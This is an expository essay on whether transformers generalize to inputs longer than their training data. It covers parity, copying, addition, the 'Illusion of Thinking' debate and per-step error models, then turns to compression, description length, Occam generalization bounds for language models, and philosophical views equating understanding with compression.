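Researchers can be sure a problem is new to a model if they train the model themselves and test it on problems longer than any in its training data. *Length generalization* is correct performance on such problems. For example, researchers might train a model to add numbers of up to ten digits and then test it on twenty-digit numbers. No finite test can show that a competence has no limit, but this one comes closest, because a model can pass it only if what it learned from short inputs also works on longer ones.

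Some models do succeed on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers to count from one number to another. A simple method works at any length: look up the two endpoints, add one to the last number written, and stop at the second endpoint. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 150.

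Three other tasks went less well:

- *Parity* means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones.
- *Copying* means repeating a string exactly.
- *Addition* here means adding numbers with many digits.

The models did no better than chance on parity and addition when the inputs were just five tokens longer than those in training. Models trained to copy strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly when every token was different, but they failed on strings longer than those in training when there were only two different tokens, as in "a b a a b".

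In 2022 Cem Anil and colleagues had already found that language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems generalized poorly to longer ones. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested transformers on multiplication and other many-step problems, and suggested that they match new problems to similar ones seen in training and cannot learn systematic methods. The successes with counting and copying are evidence against such a general claim, but they don't explain why models generalize to longer inputs on some tasks and not others.

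### Why parity is hard for a transformer

In each layer, a transformer uses *attention* to update the numbers at every position, taking weighted averages of the numbers at that position and earlier ones. Changing one token in a long string usually changes these averages very little, but changing any bit reverses the string's parity.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this difference by *average sensitivity*, the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over strings. For strings of $n$ bits, the average sensitivity is $n$ for parity, roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for deciding whether most bits are ones, and 1 for reporting the first bit. Transformers learn the last two tasks well.

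Transformers can compute parity with some settings of their weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that these settings are isolated, meaning that if the input is long enough, even a tiny random change to the weights gives a substantially different function. Because training adjusts the weights in small steps, it is unlikely to find such a setting. The problem disappears when the model outputs the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit.

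Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings. A transformer's failure on parity is therefore a result of its design, and is weak evidence about how it handles other tasks.

### Predicting which abilities extend

Zhou and colleagues describe tasks in RASP-L, a programming language in which a transformer needs at most one layer to carry out each line. RASP-L has no loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples.

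A short program can copy a string without repeated tokens by finding the token just written in the original string and writing the one that follows it. If tokens repeat, that search can find several places, so the program has to keep track of exact positions. Addition also requires exact positions, to match up the digits of the two numbers. Writing the leftmost digit of the sum first, as people do, adds another difficulty, because that digit may depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

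The conjecture's most impressive success was predicting which changes would help models handle longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues labelled the place of each digit and had the models write sums from right to left, which makes a short program for addition possible. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran the whole length of the number. For parity, they had the models write down the running result at each 1 in the input, and all the models trained on up to 40 bits then succeeded on 50.

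Written steps did not always help. Steps that would seem natural to a person made the models worse at finding the most frequent symbol in a string, because producing those steps required a more complicated program than finding the answer directly.

The 2024 paper *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives a reason to doubt that a short program is necessarily easy to learn: a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together. Zhou and colleagues claim only to predict behaviour and leave open whether the trained weights carry out anything like the program.

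Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a precise version of this idea in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They use C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions where some condition holds and add, subtract or compare the counts. Their theorem concerns an idealized learner that sees every input up to length $n/2$ and picks nearly the simplest transformer that gets them all right. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every large enough $n$, the transformer it picks is also right on all inputs up to length $n$.

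They prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity, copy arbitrary strings or add arbitrarily long numbers. Copying is impossible because counts hold too little information. A program keeps a fixed number of counts, and a count up to 1,000 takes only about ten bits, but copying a thousand random bits requires keeping all thousand.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings defined by simple patterns, using inputs up to length 50, and tested them up to length 150. The models generalized to longer strings on the 13 sets that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for models trained up to length 200 and tested up to 500.

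The theory also predicts when a model needs *position encodings*, numbers that mark each token's place in the input. For example, a model needs them to check whether a row of identical letters has an even length, because the program has to distinguish odd positions from even ones. Huang and colleagues found that models without position encodings also generalized to longer inputs on tasks whose programs don't use position.

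However, the theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no general procedure can calculate a sufficient training length, even for C-RASP programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, a sufficient length can be calculated, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Two different programs can therefore give the same output on every input tested so far but differ on longer ones.

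*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) gives a small example with four transformers of different sizes. All four got every answer right on the training lengths, which went up to 12, so their answers there couldn't distinguish them. By length 50, three had fallen to nearly chance, while the largest was still perfect at length 1,000.

Success on much longer inputs is good evidence that a model uses the same mechanism at different lengths, but that mechanism may be very simple. For example, a model that copies a string by searching for the last token it wrote needs no information about what the string means.

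### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Outsiders can also test commercial models on longer problems, though they usually can't tell whether the training data included equally long ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. They used puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

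The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Including a correct algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only about 12 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and some models had stopped early, writing that they were keeping the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together, and some of the versions tested had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to solve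 the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the exact condition for a solution to exist, under which a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version. But they showed that running out of space was not the main problem with the Tower of Hanoi, because the models typically made a wrong move long before that happened. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255.

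Lawsen's computer programs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet, so a model could write one from memory. That would show that the model has the algorithm as text, but not that it follows the algorithm when it makes the moves itself.

A sudden collapse doesn't require any change of method, however. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, and that this is just high enough for it to solve eight disks half the time. It then makes about one error in 370 moves, which gives these chances of a perfect solution:

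| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.0015% |

Accuracy falls from 71% to almost nothing because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Supplying the algorithm does not help, which also fits this explanation, since a model that already had the algorithm would gain little from being given it.

Two of Apple's results are harder to explain by occasional slips. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks should have little effect on when the first error comes, although the position of a first error varies a lot by chance. Occasional slips can hardly explain why the same model almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing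 with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models may have lacked a method for them. If so, the failures on River Crossing are better evidence of a missing method than those on the Tower of Hanoi.

### A wrong method or a right one with slips

Someone who can add ten-digit numbers but never eleven-digit ones seems not to have learned addition. On this view, a model that succeeds only up to some input length has not learned a general algorithm, and claiming otherwise attributes to it an ability nobody has observed.

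Defenders can reply that a model may have the right method but too little working memory to apply it. A transformer has only a fixed number of layers to work with before it produces a token. Written steps let it do more computation before it answers, as they did for parity. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) similarly improved length generalization by running the same layers more times on harder inputs.

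Small errors can also accumulate in a long calculation, even if the method is correct. A person adding two 100-digit numbers on paper may well forget a carry, but that wouldn't show that they never learned to add. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this distinction between competence and performance to defend the claim that human linguistic competence is unbounded. But the distinction could excuse any failure, so using it to defend a model requires evidence that the model has the right method.

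The kinds of input a model fails on can be evidence about the method it learned. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to write sums from left to right, with each digit's place labelled, the models extended to longer random sums but failed completely when the carry chain was longer than any in training. In a random sum, a carry passes through the next column only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens one time in ten. Long carries are therefore rare, and a method that handles only short ones will get most random sums right. The models seem to have learned a wrong method of this kind. After Zhou and colleagues included more long carries in training, the models succeeded on these problems too.

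Researchers can also correct a model's earlier mistakes and test whether it can continue correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. The models had all the information they needed, including the plan. Most got the first step right almost every time. But in the first experiment, where models answered without writing out their steps, even the best model was making a mistake in over half of its runs within 15 turns.

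The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers. The more errors these contained, the more errors a model made. When they were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. So these models could still apply the rule late in the task, and much of the decline came from their own earlier mistakes. Earlier errors did not have this effect on reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues contrast the decline with people, who usually get better with practice, but did not test any people.

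If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it can complete a task with success rate $s$ up to a length of about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases this length from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. The difference between their limits could come entirely from reliability per step.

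The way accuracy declines can be informative as well. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose that a model has a correct method but that its attention is slightly inaccurate, so that small errors build up until they push the output over to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: $r$, a rate of noise, and $q$, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When $q = 2$, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

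$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, for instance, accuracy is above 99.99% at length 30 but only 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three reasoning models and eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included the Tower of Hanoi and two of the problems on which Dziri and colleagues had based their pessimism. The formula fitted well in almost every case, but this is only modest evidence that the models use a correct method, since a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines in accuracy.

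The one complete failure was on ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors followed no regular pattern as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths. When they made it split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its errors fitted the formula. The correct answers in the first test may therefore have come from several methods, none of which was a general algorithm for addition.

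They also predicted that a model would multiply more accurately if its attention had clearer targets. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, which labeled every digit with its place. This raised its accuracy above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Better labels probably would not help a model that lacked a workable method for multiplying.

Repeating a problem could help separate the two explanations. Random slips should vary between attempts, while a wrong rule should keep producing the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly, so the errors in their task may not have been entirely random.

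Systems built around models can solve much longer problems than a model can in a single reply. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. If every move carried the same risk, the system would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million to have even a 50% chance of doing this. The system as a whole could handle a puzzle of this length, but its success was partly due to its design.

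It is similarly unclear how much credit a model deserves when it uses a tool. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that giving external memory to state space models, an alternative to transformers, helped them generalize to longer problems. Models trained on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 8 disks got at least 99.75% of tokens right with 12 disks, but the share of solutions that were entirely correct varied between training runs. At 99.75% accuracy, if errors were independent, about nine in ten sequences of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one.

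A chatbot that uses a computer program to add two numbers can add far longer numbers than it could alone. Because the program does the adding, a correct sum is evidence that the model can choose or write a suitable program, but little evidence of how the model itself would add.

### What ten-digit addition already rules out

A competence that stops at some length can still cover far too many inputs for a table. Suppose that a model with 8 billion weights correctly adds any two numbers of up to ten digits and always fails with eleven. Like the device in Levesque's Book C, a table of these sums would need $10^{20}$ entries. Each sum can be anything up to about 20 billion, so it takes about 34 bits to store. The whole table would need

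$$10^{20} \times 34 = 3.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits.}$$

At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold about $2.9 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so the table is about $10^{11}$ times too large. Storing each pair in only one order would halve the table, and using all 16 bits of every weight would increase the capacity about fourfold, but the table would still be billions of times too large.

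This argument doesn't require the model to be reliable. If the model used its entire capacity to store a table of sums, the table would hold about 850 million of them, and a random ten-digit problem would have about one chance in 100 billion of being included. A model that got only 1% of random ten-digit sums right would still do about a billion times better than that table.

A language model that fails to add eleven-digit numbers may still represent numbers in a structured way. A mechanical adding machine with ten wheels can't add eleven-digit numbers because it has no eleventh wheel. Yet each of its wheels represents one digit and passes carries to the next, and its answers depend on those wheels.

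## Compression and what it guarantees about new cases

A model that adds ten-digit numbers correctly takes up about a hundred-billionth of the space that a table of the sums would need, so it has in effect compressed the table. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument are about this kind of compression. In information theory, predicting data and compressing them are the same task. Under certain conditions, a compact rule that fits past cases will almost certainly fit most new ones.

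### Turning predictions into a file

One bit can pick between two equally likely possibilities, so three bits can pick out one of eight. More generally, an event to which a model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so an event with probability 1 takes none. The bits for successive events add up because their probabilities multiply.

Suppose a message consists of the letters A and B. An *even* model gives each letter a probability of 1/2 every time. A *repeating* model does the same for the first letter, but then gives a probability of 7/8 to whichever letter came last. Two messages would cost the following:

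| Message | Even model | Repeating model |
|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 8 bits | 5.2 bits |
| ABABABAB | 8 bits | 22 bits |

With the repeating model, the first letter of AAAABBBB takes 1 bit, the switch to B takes 3 bits, and each of the six repeats takes 0.19 bits. In ABABABAB, every letter after the first is a switch, so each takes 3 bits.

A file can't contain 0.19 of a bit. *Arithmetic coding* avoids the problem by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1:

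1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it among the possible letters in proportion to their probabilities, and keep the part that belongs to the actual letter. The first A leaves 0 to 0.5, and the second leaves seven eighths of that, 0 to 0.4375.
3. Do the same for each remaining letter. After AAAABBBB, the interval runs from about 0.3069 to 0.3350.
4. Send just enough binary digits to identify a number in that interval. Here 010100 is enough, because any binary fraction that starts with those six digits lies between 0.3125 and 0.3281.

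The receiver uses the same model to work backwards from the number. The number is in the lower half, so the first letter is A, and the remaining letters are found the same way. A likely message leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to locate. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that, with exact arithmetic, the file is at most two bits longer than $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole message, however long the message is.

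That quantity is also the training penalty, so a model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is the size of the file it could compress the text into. A compressor can also serve as a predictor if we treat a continuation as probable when it adds little to the length of the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete photographs, with very noisy results.

### Compressing the data and compressing the model

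The receiver can't decode the file without the model, so a fair count includes both. The *description length* of data $D$ with the help of a model $M$ is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed for the data once the receiver has it. If it takes 100 bits to describe the repeating model, using it for AAAABBBB would be a waste. But for a long message in which seven letters in eight repeat the one before, it saves 0.46 bits a letter and pays for itself after about 220 letters.

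Ordinary training lowers only $L(D \mid M)$. The number of weights is fixed in advance, and the file that holds them stays the same size during training. In one respect, training makes the model longer to describe. As Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, anyone can recreate an untrained network from its design and a random seed, which together take very few bits to specify. Whether training tends to find models with short descriptions anyway is a separate question.

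Confusing the two terms can make a model look like a far better compressor than it is. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, on a gigabyte of small greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. Their abstract reports that Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. The paper's results table gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which is still better than either format. But Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues included them, the compressed images came to 14,048% of the original size and the speech to 14,021%.

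The penalty is this large mostly because the test is small. Llama 3's training text would compress to roughly 6.3 terabytes, so adding the smaller version's 16 gigabytes of weights would lengthen the file by only a quarter of one per cent. Small models can beat gzip even on one gigabyte. Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights on a tenth of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and it compressed the full gigabyte to 17.7% of its original size with its weights included, compared with 32.3% for gzip. However, it more than doubled the size of the images.

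Chinchilla's success at compressing images is good evidence of shared computation, since the same weights were used for text, images and sound, but it is poor evidence that the model had information about what the images showed. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar shades, and a model that picks up this regularity from the start of a patch can save many bits on the rest. Later work has treated compression as a practical tool or a way to measure models. *LUMI* (2026), which concerns image compression, notes that a language model needs an added interface for pixels because it takes text tokens as input. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use.

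### Charging for learning without sending the weights

Counting every weight at full precision overstates how much a model has learned. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) illustrates this with two sets of labelled images. With ten equally likely labels, each label takes 3.3 bits, so the labels for the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST take 199,000 bits without any model. Sending a trained network's weights at 32 bits each would take more than 8.6 million bits. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the weights would take over 2,500 times as many bits as the labels.

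*Prequential coding* never sends the weights. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the pictures, but only Alice has the labels. They agree on a network, a training program and a random seed, and then proceed as follows:

1. Alice encodes the first batch of labels with the untrained network, which amounts to guessing.
2. Bob decodes them, and both train their networks on that batch. They now have identical networks.
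3. Alice encodes the next batch using the trained network, both train again, and so on to the end.

If $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ items, the total cost is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i).$$

The number of bits used to encode each label depends on the probability the network gave that label before training on it. The total includes the extra bits from poor predictions early in training, which is how the code accounts for learning. Blier and Ollivier used this method to compress the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, and the CIFAR-10 labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300.

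Under this method, memorizing data doesn't count as compressing it. A network can learn to reproduce random labels perfectly, but seeing the first thousand doesn't help it predict the next. No other method would do better, because there are far fewer short files than possible sets of labels. Blier and Ollivier prove that, whatever the code, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on random labels is at most about one in 500,000. Conversely, a network that generalizes well at every stage of training must compress well. This makes part of step 3 exact, since predicting data well before the network has seen them is the same as compressing them.

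Language models usually train on most of their text only once, and the training program records the loss on each passage before adjusting the weights. The sum of those losses is the prequential code length for the text. Subtracting the final model's total loss on the same text from this length gives an estimate of how much information the weights contain. Finzi and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so by this measure a model with four times as many weights contained about twice as much information.

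That subtraction is a rule of thumb, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) says that it is not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, have since proved that, on average, the difference is an upper bound on a form of the trained network's description length. Their proof applies to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, which language models don't do because nobody can predict every next word.

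### The Occam bound

Compressing past data guarantees something about future data because there are few short rules. The classic result is from *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), named after the maxim to prefer simpler explanations.

Suppose that someone fixes a language for writing rules, then draws $m$ examples independently from some source and finds a rule of $L$ bits that gets all of them right. Call a rule *bad* if it would get more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases wrong. The chance that a particular bad rule gets all $m$ examples right is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $2^L$ rules of $L$ bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the examples is less than

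$$2^L e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error on new cases from the same source is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples, with $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.7%. Anyone who finds such a rule can be 99% confident that it will be right on at least 99.3% of new cases.

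The theorem gives no such guarantee for a lookup table whose only description is a list of the examples. Storing 100,000 yes-or-no answers takes 100,000 bits, so the bound on the error rate exceeds 69%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The theorem therefore distinguishes between compressing the examples and storing them.

A similar bound covers rules that get some of the examples wrong:

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

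It is looser. With the same numbers, the error on new cases could be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than on the examples.

### Bounds for language models

For years these formulas gave no useful bounds for language models because the models had so many weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first bounds that guaranteed performance better than random guessing. Successive words in a text aren't independent, so the paper counted whole documents as examples, which left far fewer examples than weights.

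An ordinary version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights got a bound of 70.76 bits per token, far worse than the 15.62 bits from picking tokens at random. Restricting the training so that a much shorter list of numbers determined every change to the weights lowered the bound to 12.12 bits per token. It also guaranteed that the model's first choice of the next token would be wrong no more than 96.41% of the time. This modest guarantee applies only to the restricted model, which was much worse than the original and often wrote ungrammatical text.

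In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted individual tokens as examples instead of whole documents, with mathematics that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. This gave them 1.2 trillion examples instead of a few million, so they no longer had to severely weaken the model. They applied the method to Llama 2 models whose weights other researchers had rounded to two bits each. The version with 7 billion weights had a guaranteed error of at most 47.5% on the next token. The version with 70 billion weights had a higher limit, 58.3%, because its larger size outweighed its better predictions.

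More recent work has largely fixed the problem of the guarantee getting worse as models get better. Finzi and colleagues derived a bound that improves with model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights. In a typical case, it limits the loss on new tokens to about 2.6 bits above the training loss. The training loss is about 2.9 bits and random guessing would give a loss of about 16 bits, so the bound is informative but still loose.

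*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of what a model learns than prequential coding, which uses bits to encode every accidental detail of the training text, including details from which the model learns nothing. In the new method, a *student* model generates candidate passages, and a *teacher* model trained on real text selects one. The sender records only the number of the selected passage, and the student trains on that passage. A receiver with the same starting student and random seed can generate the same candidates and repeat the training without the teacher or the real text. The record takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's.

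For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, these codes took about 1 bit per weight, well below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found a weight can hold. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. The resulting bounds for models with a billion or more weights were the tightest yet, and they improved with size. They apply to the student but not to the teacher that learned from real text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to later training on problems whose answers a program can check, and counts only the bits needed to describe the change in the weights.

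### New cases from the same source

These guarantees cover only new cases from the same source as the examples. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*, say the theorem justifies the principle, "albeit in a restricted setting". If a rule fits 100,000 sums of up to ten digits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work for eleven digits, however short the rule is. The theorem also doesn't cover open problems in mathematics, because they aren't random draws from the training text.

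Even within the source, a model with an average error rate of 0.7% can get every case of some kind wrong, provided that such cases make up no more than 0.7% of the total. Zhou and colleagues trained models that failed on carries longer than any in training. Long carries are rare in random sums, so these models could still have met a bound like this one.

The token-level bounds are narrower still. Lotfi and colleagues note that their guarantee covers different next tokens drawn after the contexts in the dataset, but not new contexts. They argue that many different words could follow most contexts, so a model can't meet the bound by recitation, and that the quantity they bound closely tracks how well GPT-2 models of different sizes do on other tests. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weak because they compare only a few models, whose scores improve with size, and almost any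 measure that also improves with size would track those scores.

### How the rule works

In the Occam bound, $L$ is the length of some description of the rule, and the machine that applies the rule need not resemble that description. For example, a short program can print all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A machine that stores those sums in a table gives the same answers as one that uses the school method, so the short program describes both and they get the same guarantee. A small $L$ therefore doesn't even rule out a table. We can rule one out for a language model because there are too many possible inputs to store.

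The description need not be simple in any ordinary sense either. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the proof works because there are few short rules, and that their simplicity plays no part. Suppose someone writes down a thousand very complicated rules before seeing any data. If one of them fits 100,000 examples, the same calculation guarantees an error of at most about 0.01%, because a thousand rules is a very small set to search. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly attributes the advantage to choosing a simpler *class* of rules before learning starts.

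This is a reason not to read step 4 into the theorem. A short description that fits the data will probably keep fitting similar data, but it may do so by exploiting any kind of regularity. The theorem would give the stenographer's shorthand for Brahe's notebooks an excellent guarantee for further notebooks by Brahe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses prequential coding to measure what a model absorbs in training, and specifies that it means predictive information, "not semantic or representation-level information".

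Learning crude regularities can be enough to give a model a nontrivial generalization bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, so that a model could learn which words tend to occur together but nothing about their order. The bound got worse, but in bits per token it was still better than guessing.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with tables that predict each token from the ones just before it. A table using one preceding token had a bound of 10.5 bits per token. A table using four was so large that its bound rose to 22.4, worse than guessing. GPT-2's bound was 7.6, so a short-range table of word sequences can't explain its guarantee. But when they limited GPT-2 to the four preceding tokens, its bound was 7.9. Nearly all the compression that the bound certifies could therefore come from patterns a few words long, and a model limited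 to four tokens can't keep track of who is present in a scene or what they want.

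## Is understanding a kind of compression?

If nearly all of a model's guaranteed compression could come from patterns a few words long, compression seems a poor guide to whether the model has grasped what a text is about. Yet some computer scientists and philosophers hold that to understand something is to compress it. On that view, step 4 of the argument is close to true by definition, and a model that compressed astronomy books well enough would understand astronomy. A more cautious view, that understanding makes compression possible, supports step 4 much less.

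### From an identity to a side effect

In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2005) argues that "comprehension is compression!" He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the facts. He borrows from Leibniz the point that some equation will pass through any set of points scattered at random on a page, but it will be extremely complicated. Likewise, some program can always print a given set of facts, because it can simply contain them, but such a program explains nothing. Chaitin therefore holds that a theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts.

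Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*, argued that the length of a theory matters more than the time it takes to run. Chess makes this hard to accept. The rules fit on a page, and a very short program that used them to search every possible continuation would play perfectly given unlimited time. By Chaitin's measure, there is almost nothing more to understand about chess, but someone who has just learned the rules hardly understands the game. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises the same difficulty about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. Its weights held megabytes of information after training, though classical information theory implies that it learned next to nothing.

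The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connect compression with intelligence more broadly. Since 2006 Hutter has sponsored a prize for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia without losing a character, because he believes that doing this well takes something close to intelligence. Schmidhuber links the two because we don't need to store something separately if we can already predict it, a point Queloz and Beckmann quote. He also proposed that people find something interesting while they are still discovering shorter ways to describe it. This would explain why both random noise and a tune we know by heart are boring.

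Sutskever applies the idea to language models, describing human language as a "projection of the world onto text". He argues that compressing the text well enough requires recovering the rules of the world behind it. His example is a detective story at the point where the detective is about to name the murderer, so the next token is a name. To predict that name reliably, a model must infer who lied and why, because relying only on the pattern that the butler is often guilty gives poor predictions.

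Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, also equate understanding with compression, but they conclude that networks trained in the usual way do not understand what they learn, because they do not compress it rigorously.

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Just before an exam, a logic student may be able to recite more proofs than the teacher. The teacher has memorized less but can reconstruct the proofs from a few facts and methods, and so understands logic better.

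Philosophers of science had proposed similar views before. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of facts we must accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher later proposed that it does so by using the same few patterns of argument to reach many conclusions. Wilkenfeld agrees with the main idea but drops the requirement that understanding consist of arguments, and adds that a person must be able to use the compressed representation.

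Queloz and Beckmann make the weakest claim. They identify understanding with having a mental model of how things in a domain are related. This model makes the domain more predictable and so easier to describe briefly, but they treat that compression as only a "shadow" of the model. *Compressing Graphs* also combines the two ideas, describing what a person understands as a compressible network of connections.

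Queloz and Beckmann's account explains why understanding should lead to compression. Step 4 depends on the reverse inference, from compression to understanding, which fails if something other than understanding can produce the same compression.

### A formal version of the detective story

A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* tests whether a model can learn to reason backwards in this way from training data generated by a program that never does.

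In one experiment, a program generated sequences from eight symbols, using a table of the chances that each symbol would follow each of the others. A transformer received the table and then had to predict a sequence of 512 symbols. When the researchers hid part of the table, the transformer first learned to use the visible part. Later it also learned to estimate the missing chances from the symbols that had appeared so far, which the generating program never did because it only read from the table. The transformer's final loss matched the lowest possible from combining the two methods.

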